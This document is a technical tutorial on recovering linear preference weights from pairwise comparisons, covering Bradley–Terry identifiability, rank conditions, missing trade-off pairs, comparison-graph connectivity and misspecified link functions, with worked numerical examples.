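# Recovering preference models from pairwise comparisons when some kinds of pairs are missing

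## What does it mean to recover a preference model from comparisons?

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by showing a person two options and asking which they prefer. Many people who could not score a wine can still choose between two glasses, and a statistician can estimate a score for every option from enough of these choices. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical form in 1927, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo modelled chess tournaments similarly in 1929. Market researchers and transport planners have relied on pairwise comparisons for decades. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists newer uses, such as deciding who should receive a donated kidney, how to share food among food banks and how a language model should respond to a prompt. Developers of language models also use pairwise comparisons to fit reward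 models, which score outputs to guide the training of another model.

Recovering a preference model means using people's choices to infer the function that produced them. More answers help only up to a point, because the result also depends heavily on which pairs people saw. Two quite different functions can predict the same answers to every question in a survey but different answers to a question the survey left out.

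### Two features and one choice probability

Suppose that people compare written answers, and that they care about accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 5 on which more is better. Utility is a number for how much a person values an option. Here it is a weighted sum:

u = 2 × accuracy + 1 × brevity

The true weights are w = (2, 1), so one point of accuracy is worth two points of brevity. The analyst has to infer these weights. *Stated Choice Methods* (Louviere, Hensher and Swait, 2000), a textbook on choice surveys, traces the assumption that people value a thing for its properties to Lancaster's 1966 work in economics. The book treats this assumption as the point where its subject departs from traditional consumer theory.

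Let answer A have accuracy 4 and brevity 1, and answer B accuracy 3 and brevity 2. Subtracting B's features from A's gives the feature difference δ = (1, −1), which means A is one point more accurate and one point less brief. With weights w = (2, 1), the utilities are 9 and 8. The gap between them can be computed directly from the feature difference, as w·δ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

People do not pick the option with the higher utility every time. A link function is an increasing curve that turns the utility gap into a probability of choosing the first option. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, that curve is the logistic one:

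P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·δ))

With a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368 and 1 / 1.368 is about 0.731, so A wins about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model's older form, in which each option has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. Strengths of e^9 and e^8 give the first option the same 0.731 probability of winning. Other link functions exist (the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve), and the choice among them matters more than it may seem at this stage. In the classical model, every option has its own free score. The version with shared feature weights is more useful here because the weights apply to answers nobody has compared yet.

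### Identifiability is a question about unlimited data

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) explains that with unlimited data on each pair in the survey, the share of people choosing the first option converges on the true choice probability, and the remaining problem is to recover the parameters from those probabilities. The weights are identifiable if only one set of weights fits the probabilities, apart from changes that no comparison could reveal. The identified set consists of all the parameter values that fit unlimited data from the design equally well, so it is a single point when the weights are identifiable.

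Say the survey contains only pairs with δ = (1, −1). The analyst learns the probability 0.731 exactly, undoes the logistic curve by taking the logarithm of the odds, 0.731 / 0.269, and gets 1. That is one equation, w₁ − w₂ = 1, with two unknowns. The identified set is a whole line. Some of its members look like this:

| Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Predicted choice at δ = (1, −1) | Predicted choice at δ = (0, 1) |
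| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| (2, 1), the truth | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| (11, 10) | 0.731 | above 0.999 |

The last column is for two equally accurate answers, one of them a point briefer. According to the four candidates, people mildly dislike brevity, ignore it, like it, or practically never choose the longer answer. Knowing in advance that both weights are positive would cut the line down to a half-line, which still has no upper end. Adding pairs with δ = (0, 1) to the survey would settle the matter at once: their 0.731 gives w₂ = 1, hence w₁ = 2. (The general test for whether a set of feature differences is rich enough is a rank condition from linear algebra.)

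This ambiguity is not estimation error, so more answers do not remove it. With 100 answers at δ = (1, −1), the estimate of w₁ − w₂ has a standard error of about 0.23, and with 10,000 answers about 0.023. The extra answers locate the line more precisely but do not shorten it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Missing Coefficients*, where they infer how much a user cares about various qualities of a text. They show that however many comparisons the user makes, the likelihood of the user's choices does not depend on the part of the weights outside the directions covered by the pairs.

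Fitting can also fail when the weights are identifiable. If five people compare the pair δ = (1, 0), and each picks the more accurate answer with probability 0.881, all five pick it about 53% of the time. When they do, a larger w₁ always makes the data more likely, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, although the underlying probability determines that w₁ = 2. Fang and colleagues describe the same failure for an option that wins every comparison. Collecting more judgments fixes the problem with high probability, provided that the true probabilities are not 0 or 1.

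The usual fix is to penalize large weights or put a prior distribution on them, either of which keeps the estimate finite. But as Li and Xu point out, when the answers would let an estimate grow without limit in some direction, its size in that direction mainly reflects how strong a penalty the analyst chose. The fix can also hide the fact that the comparisons don't identify the weights. On the line w₁ − w₂ = 1, a very small penalty on squared weights selects the point nearest to zero, which is (0.5, −0.5). The software returns this single answer, which fits every observed frequency perfectly but has the wrong sign on brevity.

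### What no comparison can reveal

If we add 100 to every utility, answers A and B score 109 and 108, but the gap is still 1 and every choice probability stays the same. In the older form of the model, multiplying all the strengths by one constant likewise changes nothing, as Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Analysts fix the constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one option's score to zero. With feature weights, no convention is needed because the constant cancels in δ. The scores are still only relative, so comparisons can establish that A is better than B but not that either is good enough to send.

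A related gap does depend on the design. The comparison graph has options as its points and a line between any two options that people have compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces and each option has a free score, each piece has its own arbitrary constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward modelling, applies this to training data in which people never compare answers across domains. Such data give no basis for comparing the scores of coding answers with those of other answers. Adding comparisons across domains would fix this, but the overall constant would still be arbitrary.

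Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of the weights when the analyst does not know how noisy the choices are. Let s be the size of the noise and write the probability as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·δ/s)). Weights of (2, 1) with s = 1 and weights of (20, 10) with s = 10 give the same choice probabilities for every possible pair. Li and Xu hold the noise size fixed. Shen and colleagues make the weights non-negative and have them sum to one, which turns the running example into w = (2/3, 1/3) with s = 1/3. Both conventions preserve the ratio of 2 to 1, which is what an analyst wants for most purposes. Comparing weights between people is riskier. If one person's fitted weights are (2, 1) and another's are (4, 2), the second person may care twice as much or may answer with half the noise.

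### Sign patterns

The sign pattern of a pair is the list of signs in its feature difference: which option is ahead on which feature, without regard to how far. For A and B it is (+, −). Showing B first would make it (−, +), but the question is the same. So with d features and no ties there are 2^d sign patterns and only 2^(d−1) distinct kinds of pair. Here they are for two features, and for three once courtesy joins the list:

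| Features | Sign pattern, in either order | Type of pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, brevity | (+, +) or (−, −) | Dominance |
| Accuracy, brevity | (+, −) or (−, +) | Trade-off |
| Accuracy, brevity, courtesy | (+, +, +) or (−, −, −) | Dominance |
| Accuracy, brevity, courtesy | (+, +, −) or (−, −, +) | Trade-off |
| Accuracy, brevity, courtesy | (+, −, +) or (−, +, −) | Trade-off |
| Accuracy, brevity, courtesy | (−, +, +) or (+, −, −) | Trade-off |

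In a dominance pair, one option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. In a trade-off pair, each option is better on at least one feature. With two features, ties add two patterns, (+, 0) and (0, +), which are both dominance pairs. Without ties, there is only one kind of dominance pair, but the number of kinds of trade-off grows with the number of features, reaching 511 with ten features.

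The two types carry different information. Any positive weights favour the better option in a dominance pair, so learning which option the majority chose tells the analyst nothing about the 2 to 1 ratio. In the trade-off δ = (1, −1), a majority for A shows that accuracy outweighs brevity. (How large the majority is can be informative in both cases, if the analyst knows the link function.)

People also find trade-offs the hardest comparisons to answer. Flanigan and Si use the dilemma of a runaway trolley that will hit either 1,000 strangers or the respondent's mother. Two strongly held priorities support opposite answers, and a respondent forced to choose may answer more or less arbitrarily. A researcher who wants clean data therefore has a reason to avoid these pairs.

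### How patterns go missing

A restricted sampling design is a rule for choosing pairs under which some feature differences never occur. People rarely choose such a design on purpose. It usually results from ordinary decisions about where options come from and which answers to keep.

Some kinds of pairs can be missing because the options all come from one source. Economists met this problem in shopping data, since a market offers only the products that firms make. Helveston and colleagues' *Pooling SP and RP Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* gives the example of an inexpensive electric car with a 500-mile range, which no buyer could have chosen or turned down. Surveys with invented products can supply the missing combinations. Similarly, if a writer becomes more accurate only by writing more, every pair of that writer's answers has the pattern (+, −). If a skilled writer's answers are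 paired with a careless writer's, most of the differences may be (+, +). The source can affect the estimated weights as well as their precision. Shen and colleagues show that when the assumed choice model is wrong, the weights their method settles on depend on the pool of options used for the comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Trade-offs between two features are rarer when the features rise and fall together. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of answers with human ratings on several attributes, correctness and coherence each had a correlation above 0.6 with helpfulness. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) found strong relations among people's ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness. If two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.6, about 30% of randomly drawn pairs are still trade-offs. The share falls to about 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and to under 5%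 at 0.99. Only a perfect correlation eliminates trade-offs, but when they are rare, a small survey may contain few or none. A survey designer who controls the options can break such a correlation, and Louviere and colleagues blame poor experimental design for much of the confounding of influences in choice studies.

Some filters remove trade-offs by construction. *MIRA* (2026), a project on generating videos of hands handling objects, scores each video on three reward dimensions, and each score counts as a vote for the video, a vote against it or an abstention. In a training pair, the preferred video must have at least two votes for it and none against, and the rejected video must have at least two votes against it and none for, so every remaining pair is a dominance pair when measured by votes.

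Other filters remove pairs that are hard to judge. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. People disagree for many reasons, but one likely reason is that each output is better on a different feature. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum gap in overall score and then keeps the four pairs with the widest gaps for each instruction. In the running example, a minimum utility gap of 2 would keep a trade-off such as δ = (2, −1), which has a gap of 3, and drop δ = (1, −1). If no two answers differed by more than one point on either feature, this filter would remove every pair with the (+, −) pattern.

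Researchers have sensible reasons for leaving out some kinds of pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgements after three days, and they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were unreliable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs judged "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but a model's errors on close comparisons don't affect its score.

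A filter can also distort how often each option wins among the pairs it keeps. Shen and colleagues had a language model play each user and judge every pair twice, once in each order, and they kept only the pairs on which the two judgements agreed. Suppose the two judgements were independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model. For the trade-off pair δ = (1, −1), where A wins with probability 0.731, they would agree about 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the dominance pair δ = (1, 1). Among the trade-off pairs that survived, A would win with probability 0.881 instead of 0.731, as it would for a user with weights (4, 2).

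## When do the choices fix the weights if the noise is known?

A design can leave out most kinds of pairs and still determine the weights if the options within the remaining pairs differ in enough independent ways. To make this exact, suppose utility is a weighted sum of d features and the analyst knows the link function, including the size of the noise.

### The rank condition

A set of feature differences spans the feature space if every vector with d entries is a sum of multiples of those differences. With two features, any two non-zero differences span it unless one is a multiple of the other.

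When utility is linear and the link function is known and strictly increasing, the weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences in the design span the whole feature space.

For the proof, let F be the link function, w the true weights and v some other candidate. The candidate fits unlimited data when F(v·δ) = F(w·δ) for every δ in the design. Since F is strictly increasing, this means v·δ = w·δ, or x·δ = 0 where x = v − w, for every such δ.

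Suppose first that the differences span the space. Then x is a combination of them, x = a₁δ₁ + … + aₖδₖ, so x·x = a₁(x·δ₁) + … + aₖ(x·δₖ) = 0. But x·x is the sum of the squared entries of x, so x is zero and v = w.

Now suppose that the vectors δ in the design do not span the space. Then there is a non-zero x with x·δ = 0 for every δ in the design. For every non-zero number t, the weights w + tx differ from w but give the same choice probabilities, so the choices do not fix the weights.

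*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proves the theorem for the logistic curve. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves it for other increasing curves and for rankings of several options.

The rank of a design is the number of independent directions among its feature differences. If the rank is r, the identified set has d − r dimensions. It is a point when r = d, a line when r = d − 1, and a plane when r = d − 2. An analyst therefore needs at least d different pairs to fix the weights, and d pairs are enough if their feature differences are independent. As with two features, knowing that all the weights are positive cannot reduce a line or a plane to a point, because a small enough step along x keeps every weight positive.

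### Predicting trade-offs from dominance pairs

Sign patterns play no part in the theorem, so a missing pattern does no harm in itself. Take a survey that contains only dominance pairs, of two kinds: δ = (1, 1) and δ = (2, 1). With weights of (2, 1) the utility gaps are 3 and 5, and people choose the better answer with probabilities 0.953 and 0.993. An analyst who knows that the curve is logistic takes the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) and gets back 3 and 5:

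w₁ + w₂ = 3

2w₁ + w₂ = 5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2, so w₂ = 1. These weights predict every trade-off pair, although nobody in the survey faced one. For δ = (1, −1), the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.731. For δ = (1, −3), the gap is −1 and the probability is 0.269. The analyst can also find these predictions without solving for the weights. For example, (1, −1) equals 2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1), and the log-odds combine in the same way to give 2 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 1.

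Trade-off pairs alone can also determine the weights. The pairs (1, −1) and (1, −2), with log-odds of 1 and 0, give the same weights as before, which then predict every dominance pair. When the features can take any value on a scale, each sign pattern without ties contains enough vectors to span the space, so a survey could use only one pattern.

Yes-or-no features allow fewer distinct differences between options. If the analyst codes accuracy and brevity as 0 or 1, the only difference with the pattern (+, +) is (1, 1), so a survey of such pairs can determine only w₁ + w₂. Adding the dominance pair (1, 0), where the options tie on brevity, would be enough to determine both weights.

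All of this relies on the known curve to turn 95.3% and 99.3% into 3 and 5. The rank condition also does not measure how precisely the weights can be estimated. Bower and Balzano show that it is equivalent to checking that the average of the matrices δδᵀ over the pairs has a smallest eigenvalue above zero. That eigenvalue is about 0.07 for the two dominance pairs and 0.5 for a survey of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both surveys pass, but Bower and Balzano's bound on the estimation error grows as the eigenvalue shrinks.

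### Features that never vary on their own

A lack of independent variation breaks the condition. The table shows three ways this can happen, where t is any number.

| In every pair | Change in the weights that no answer reveals | What remains identifiable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two answers are equally courteous | Courtesy + t | The accuracy and brevity weights, if those two features vary independently |
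| The difference in citations is twice the difference in accuracy | Accuracy + 2t, citations − t | Accuracy weight + 2 × citations weight |
| An "overall" score is the sum of accuracy and brevity | Accuracy + t, brevity + t, overall − t | Accuracy + overall, and brevity + overall |

The third row follows an example by Zhao and colleagues. No two of its features have to be proportional, so checking the features two at a time would miss the problem.

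Their other example is about proportional features. A car maker studies two buyers and two cars, and the effects of price and fuel economy grow in proportion to a buyer's income. On normalized scales, the first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has 1 and 0.5. The price and economy differences are therefore in the ratio 4 to 3 whatever the buyer's income, so weights of −1 on price and 8/3 on economy fit exactly as well as weights of 1 and 0. Under the first set, a high price puts richer buyers off more, while under the second it attracts them more. This disagreement doesn't affect predictions for these two cars, but it does for a third car with a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.2. For a buyer with a normalized income of 1, the third car has a 40% chance of beating the first car under the first set of weights and a 60% chance under the second.

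Price and fuel economy both vary here, so checking that no feature is constant does not guarantee that the choices fix the weights. The two cars satisfy a condition that Schäfer and Hüllermeier published in 2018, and Zhao and colleagues use the example to refute it.

When the rank condition fails, all weights in the identified set still give the same probability for a new pair exactly when its feature difference is a linear combination of the surveyed ones. A survey that compares only equally courteous answers can therefore be good enough for choosing between other equally courteous answers. Li and Xu also restore uniqueness by setting the free part of the weights to zero, which leaves the probability of every surveyed choice unchanged. This convention adds no information, and it selects the same weights as a very small penalty does.

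Zhao and colleagues also drew random samples of people from a dataset of 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The condition failed in at most 0.23% of samples with ten or more people. But each person had ranked all ten kinds, so nothing restricted the pairs. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the condition fails in a survey where a filter has made two features vary together.

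### When people consider only some of the features

The theorem assumes that people weigh every feature in every pair. In Bower and Balzano's salient feature model, people attend only to features that stand out. A selection rule determines which features count in each pair, and the feature difference is reduced by setting its other entries to 0. If the analyst knows the rule, the same proof shows that the weights are identifiable exactly when the reduced differences span the space.

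One such rule keeps the t features on which the two options differ most. If people considered every feature, the dominance pairs (2, 1) and (3, 1) would determine both weights. With t = 1, these pairs reduce to (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the choices don't determine the brevity weight. Selective attention can also help identify the weights. With the redundant overall score from the table, the differences (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) span only two dimensions, but they reduce to (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which span all three.

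An analyst who overlooks selective attention can get the wrong weights even when the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, but consider only the larger difference in each pair. The pair with δ = (2, 1) then has log-odds of 4, from accuracy alone, and the pair with δ = (1, 2) has log-odds of 2, from brevity alone. Assuming full attention, the analyst solves 2w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 and gets weights of (2, 0), which give brevity no weight. Both models fit these two pairs perfectly. A third pair with δ = (1, 3) would distinguish them, since selective attention gives a probability of 0.953 and full attention with weights (2, 0) gives 0.881.

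The evidence for the model is mixed. It was motivated by a study in which Kaufman and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, yet A beat C only 70% of the time. No single utility per district can produce these choice probabilities, because the gap between A and C would be the sum of the other two gaps, so A would beat C at least as often as it beat B. Bower and Balzano fitted their model to these comparisons, and its ranking was closer to people's own rankings than the full-attention model's on six of seven test sets. The two models did about equally well on comparisons of shoes. In both cases the researchers chose t by trying several values on held-out data, whereas the theorem assumes the selection rule is known.

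### Options without features

Some surveys compare options that have no recorded features, such as chess players or answers that nobody has rated for accuracy. The theorem also covers models that fit a separate, free score for each option, if the analyst gives the model one feature per option, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The feature difference between options i and j is 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

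For that pair, x·δ = 0 exactly when xᵢ = xⱼ. If this holds along every line of the comparison graph, x must be constant within each connected piece but can differ between pieces, so each piece's scores have their own arbitrary constant. The scores are therefore identifiable, apart from one overall constant, exactly when the graph is connected.

Connecting ten options in a graph takes only nine of the 45 possible pairs. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 2, then A would beat C with log-odds of 3, even if no one compares A with C.

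### Disconnected graphs with shared features

Shared features can make up for missing lines in the comparison graph. Li and Xu give an example with four options, whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so the graph has two pieces. But the feature differences within these pairs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span the plane.

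If the features are accuracy and brevity with weights (2, 1), the log-odds are 3 and 1. The equations w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ − w₂ = 1 then have the solution (2, 1). The four utilities are 0, 3, 1 and 2, so the second option would beat the fourth with probability 0.731, although they are in different pieces. The choices determine the weights here because all four utilities depend on the same two weights, and each piece contributes an equation for them.

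Choices on a disconnected graph don't always fix the weights. For weights without other constraints, Li and Xu's general condition amounts to requiring that no non-zero weighting of the features gives equal scores to all the options within each piece. If people instead compared (0, 0) with (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, 1), brevity would be constant within each piece, so its weight could take any value. Choices on a connected graph can also fail to fix the weights. Comparisons among (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give only feature differences that are multiples of (1, 1), so they can't fix both weights, however many lines the graph has.

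Using features in this way assumes that they account for everything people value. If coding answers have some appeal that the features miss, the offset between coding answers and the rest is again unknown. Covariate-assisted ranking allows for this by giving each option a free score in addition to its weighted features. Because the free scores can reproduce any effect of fixed features, the model needs a further convention. A common convention requires the free scores to sum to zero and be uncorrelated with every feature, which is enough for identifiability on a connected graph. On a disconnected graph, the offsets between components are still arbitrary.

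Li and Xu illustrate the convention with four options whose single feature has the values 0, 7, 2 and 1. Suppose the comparisons imply utilities of 0, 7, 5 and 0, apart from a constant. The convention then gives a feature weight of 1 and free scores of −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 and −1.5. A weight of 0, with free scores equal to the utilities, would fit just as well. The weight of 1 is the slope of the least-squares line of utility against the feature for these four options, so a different set of options could give a different weight.

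### More features than comparisons

Features that change from one comparison to the next can be easier to separate from free scores. A racehorse keeps much of its ability between races, but its jockey, starting position and the weight it carries change. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, study this setting when there may be more features than comparisons. If there are, the ordinary rank condition fails, because N pairs cannot span more than N dimensions.

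They prove that if at most k features have non-zero weights, the model is identifiable exactly when the comparison graph is connected and the differences on any 2k features remain linearly independent after the analyst removes whatever the free scores could explain.

The number is 2k because two candidates with at most k non-zero weights each can differ in up to 2k places, so only free directions with at most 2k non-zero entries can make them indistinguishable. In the example of the redundant overall score, suppose the free scores are left out and the survey contains δ = (1, 0, 1) and δ = (0, 1, 1). If the true weights are (2, 0, 0), every vector (2 + t, t, −t) fits the choices. Only t = 0 leaves a single non-zero weight, so assuming k = 1 determines the weights. Assuming k = 2 does not, because (0, −2, 2) also qualifies.

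Assuming that only a few features matter does not prevent the two simplest failures. A feature that is equal in every pair leaves a free direction with one non-zero entry, and two proportional features leave one with two non-zero entries. Both failures can occur even when k = 1. The sparsity assumption also needs a justification other than the choices, since dense and sparse weights may fit them equally well.

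Liu and colleagues tried their method on 1,114 Hong Kong races with 2,879 candidate features. It picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.6% for a model with only a score for each horse and 16.2% for a model with all the features. This modest gain in prediction does not show that the method selected the features that matter.

### When a finite estimate exists

Zhao and colleagues show that the rank condition makes the log-likelihood strictly concave, so there is at most one maximum-likelihood estimate. A finite estimate may still not exist, as when all five people in the earlier example picked the more accurate answer.

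In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for options with free scores. It uses a graph with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. As Wu and colleagues explain, once a convention fixes the constant, a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that the arrows provide a route from every option to every other. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) express the condition in terms of sport, where there must be no way to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between the groups.

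Ordinary connectedness depends only on which pairs people see, so a designer can check it before asking anyone. Strong connectedness also depends on the answers. Suppose A beats B once and C once, with no other comparisons. The graph is connected, but no arrow leads to A, so the estimate of A's score grows without limit.

Butler and Whelan show that, in such cases, the fitted probability that one option beats another lies strictly between 0 and 1 if routes lead both ways between them, is 0 or 1 if a route leads only one way, and is arbitrary if there is no route. In this example, the fitted probability that A beats B is 1, while the fitted probability that B beats C could be anything from 0 to 1. Unlimited data on the same two pairs would determine the probability that B beats C exactly.

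*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the answers reveal about the scores, to judge in advance whether Ford's condition is likely to hold. The information is low when few comparisons join parts of the graph, or when the options are so unequal that upsets are rare. If its smallest non-zero eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√n for n options. This bound is 20% for 100 options and 2% for 10,000, so the guarantee is loose for small surveys.

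With features, the corresponding problem is separation, in which some non-zero weighting of the features never scores a loser above the option that beat it. The survey with only the dominance pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1) is very prone to separation because the better answer rarely loses, only 4.7% of the time in the first kind of pair and 0.7% in the second. The estimate is finite only if the better answer wins at least once and loses at least once in each kind of pair. The estimate is finite in about one survey in 40 with ten comparisons per kind of pair, and in about 99.9% of surveys with 1,000 per kind.

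## What happens if the noise curve is wrong or unknown?

The weights (2, 1) recovered from two kinds of dominance pair depended on the logistic curve. In practice the analyst chooses the curve, often out of habit. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2022) say in *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* that this choice usually has little justification and that a wrong curve can make the estimates highly misleading.

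### Two curves, opposite predictions

Suppose a second analyst has the same probabilities, 0.953 at δ = (1, 1) and 0.993 at δ = (2, 1), but uses the normal curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model (a probit link). On that curve, 0.953 corresponds to a utility gap of 1.670 and 0.993 to a gap of 2.473:

w₁ + w₂ = 1.670

2w₁ + w₂ = 2.473

The weights are now about (0.80, 0.87). Their overall size means little because the two curves use different units, but accuracy had twice the weight of brevity before and now has slightly less.

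| Feature difference | Logistic curve, weights (2, 1) | Normal curve, weights (0.80, 0.87) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), in the survey | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| (2, 1), in the survey | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| (1, −1), not in the survey | 73.1% | 47.4% |
| (1, 2), not in the survey | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Both models fit the survey perfectly, since two equations can always be solved for two weights. But they make different predictions about which answer most people prefer in the trade-off (1, −1).

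The difference (1, −1) equals 2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1), so a majority favours accuracy exactly when the utility gap at (2, 1) is more than 1.5 times the gap at (1, 1). The ratio is 1.67 under the logistic curve and 1.48 under the normal curve, so only the logistic curve predicts a majority for accuracy. The two curves differ most at probabilities near 100%, and a survey of lopsided dominance pairs contains only such probabilities.

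A survey of the trade-off pairs (1, −1) and (1, −2), with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.5, is much less sensitive to the choice of noise curve. Fitting the normal curve gives weights of about (1.23, 0.62), which keep the ratio of 2 to 1. The fitted model predicts 96.8% at (1, 1), where the true probability is 95.3%.

### Testing the curve

The analyst can distinguish the two curves with a third dominance pair. At δ = (1, 2), the worse answer wins 18 times in 1,000 under the logistic model and about 6 times in 1,000 under the normal one. Because this difference is small and the analyst must also estimate the other two probabilities, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs nearly 3,000 answers to each of the three pairs. About 30 answers to the trade-off pair itself would be enough to distinguish 73% from 47%.

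The same kind of check works for options without features, because under a logistic link their log-odds must add up along a chain of comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on why training with human feedback makes language models too agreeable, includes an invented example that fails this check. Answer b beats c 35.6% of the time and c beats d 5.6% of the time, so b should beat d about 3% of the time, but it wins 98%. These preferences are circular, so no increasing link could reconcile them with a single utility for each answer. When the paper fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, the average rewards of two groups of answers come out in the opposite order from what the true log-odds suggest.

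A curve that passes such a test may still be wrong, because other increasing curves can match the same three probabilities and may imply different weights.

Experiments confirm that assuming the wrong noise curve can make results substantially worse. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, simulated preferences using the average of two logistic curves and moved the two curves apart in steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on preferences, assumes a single logistic curve, and its results worsened as the two moved apart. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. DPO also deteriorated in a small trial with the language model Qwen3, though the methods that estimated the curve were less stable there. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the true curve was linear, and most of the methods that assumed a logistic one performed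 significantly worse as a result. The researchers chose the true curve themselves in all these experiments, so the results don't show how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

Some of the error can come from the size of the noise rather than the shape of its curve. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one feature's weight fixed at 1, so the other estimates could not simply rescale to match the noise. One option's estimated score was off by 0.17 on average when the noise was normal, and by 0.21 when it was logistic but narrower than the model assumed. The estimated weights on the other features were almost unbiased in every case.

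### Comparing pairs with pairs

An analyst who knows only that the link function is strictly increasing and the same for every pair can still use dominance pairs to work out which answer has the higher utility in some trade-offs. Under these assumptions, a higher choice probability means a larger utility gap. In the running example, the better answer wins 99.3% of the time at (2, 1) and 98.2% of the time at (1, 2). So 2w₁ + w₂ is greater than w₁ + 2w₂, which means that w₁ is greater than w₂. If people also split evenly when the utility gap is zero, a majority must favour accuracy at (1, −1).

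The three dominance pairs provide little information beyond that. Weights of (1.01, 1) and (10, 1) put the pairs' gaps in the same order, so each can reproduce all three probabilities with a suitable increasing link. But at δ = (1, −3), the first set favours brevity and the second favours accuracy.

More pairs narrow the range, but a finite list rarely reduces it to a single ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 2.2 to 1 and the survey contains all 25 dominance pairs in which both differences are whole numbers from 1 to 5. Even unlimited answers would show only that the ratio lies between 2 and 3. Only an exact tie determines the ratio. For example, if people choose the better answer equally often at (1, 0) and (0, 2), then w₁ = 2w₂.

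When feature differences vary continuously, there are ties everywhere, and they determine the direction of the weights (their ratios and signs).

Suppose utility is linear with weights that are not all zero, and the link is strictly increasing and the same for every pair. If the design includes every feature difference in some open region, however small, the choice probabilities determine the weights up to a positive multiple.

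For the proof, let w be the true weights, and suppose other weights v, with their own strictly increasing link, give the same choice probabilities throughout the region. Take a point δ inside the region and any vector x with w·x = 0. A small step from δ along x leaves the true utility gap unchanged, so the choice probability stays the same. Since v's link is strictly increasing, the step must also leave v·δ unchanged, so v·x = 0.

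So v is perpendicular to every vector perpendicular to w, which means v = cw for some number c. A small step from δ along w raises the choice probability, so it must also raise v·δ. Therefore c is positive.

Feature differences with equal choice probability lie on parallel planes (parallel lines when there are two features), and the weight vector is perpendicular to them. This can reveal the relative weights even if every observed difference has the same sign pattern, as when one answer is always both more accurate and briefer. Suppose people choose that answer 98.5% of the time when its advantages in accuracy and brevity are (1.5, 1.2), and equally often when they are (1.3, 1.6). Losing 0.2 points of accuracy and gaining 0.4 points of brevity leaves the choice probability unchanged, so accuracy has twice the weight of brevity.

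Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, prove a version in which the link may have jumps and flat stretches. Points with equal probability can then fill a slab instead of a plane, which makes their proof longer. *Estimation and convergence rates in the distributional single index model* (2023) adapts the result to the whole distribution of an outcome, which could be useful for surveys with graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

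### Where the argument needs more variation

The rank condition does not guarantee that the data determine the weights when the link is unknown. Suppose the difference in brevity is always the square of the difference in accuracy, as in (0.5, 0.25), (1, 1) and (2, 4). These vectors span the plane, so they would determine the weights if the analyst knew the link. But they lie on a curve rather than filling a region, and along that curve the utility gap grows with the difference in accuracy under any positive weights. Every choice of positive weights therefore fits the data with some increasing link. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Convexity Constrained Single Index Model* (2017) gives a three-feature example of the same problem.

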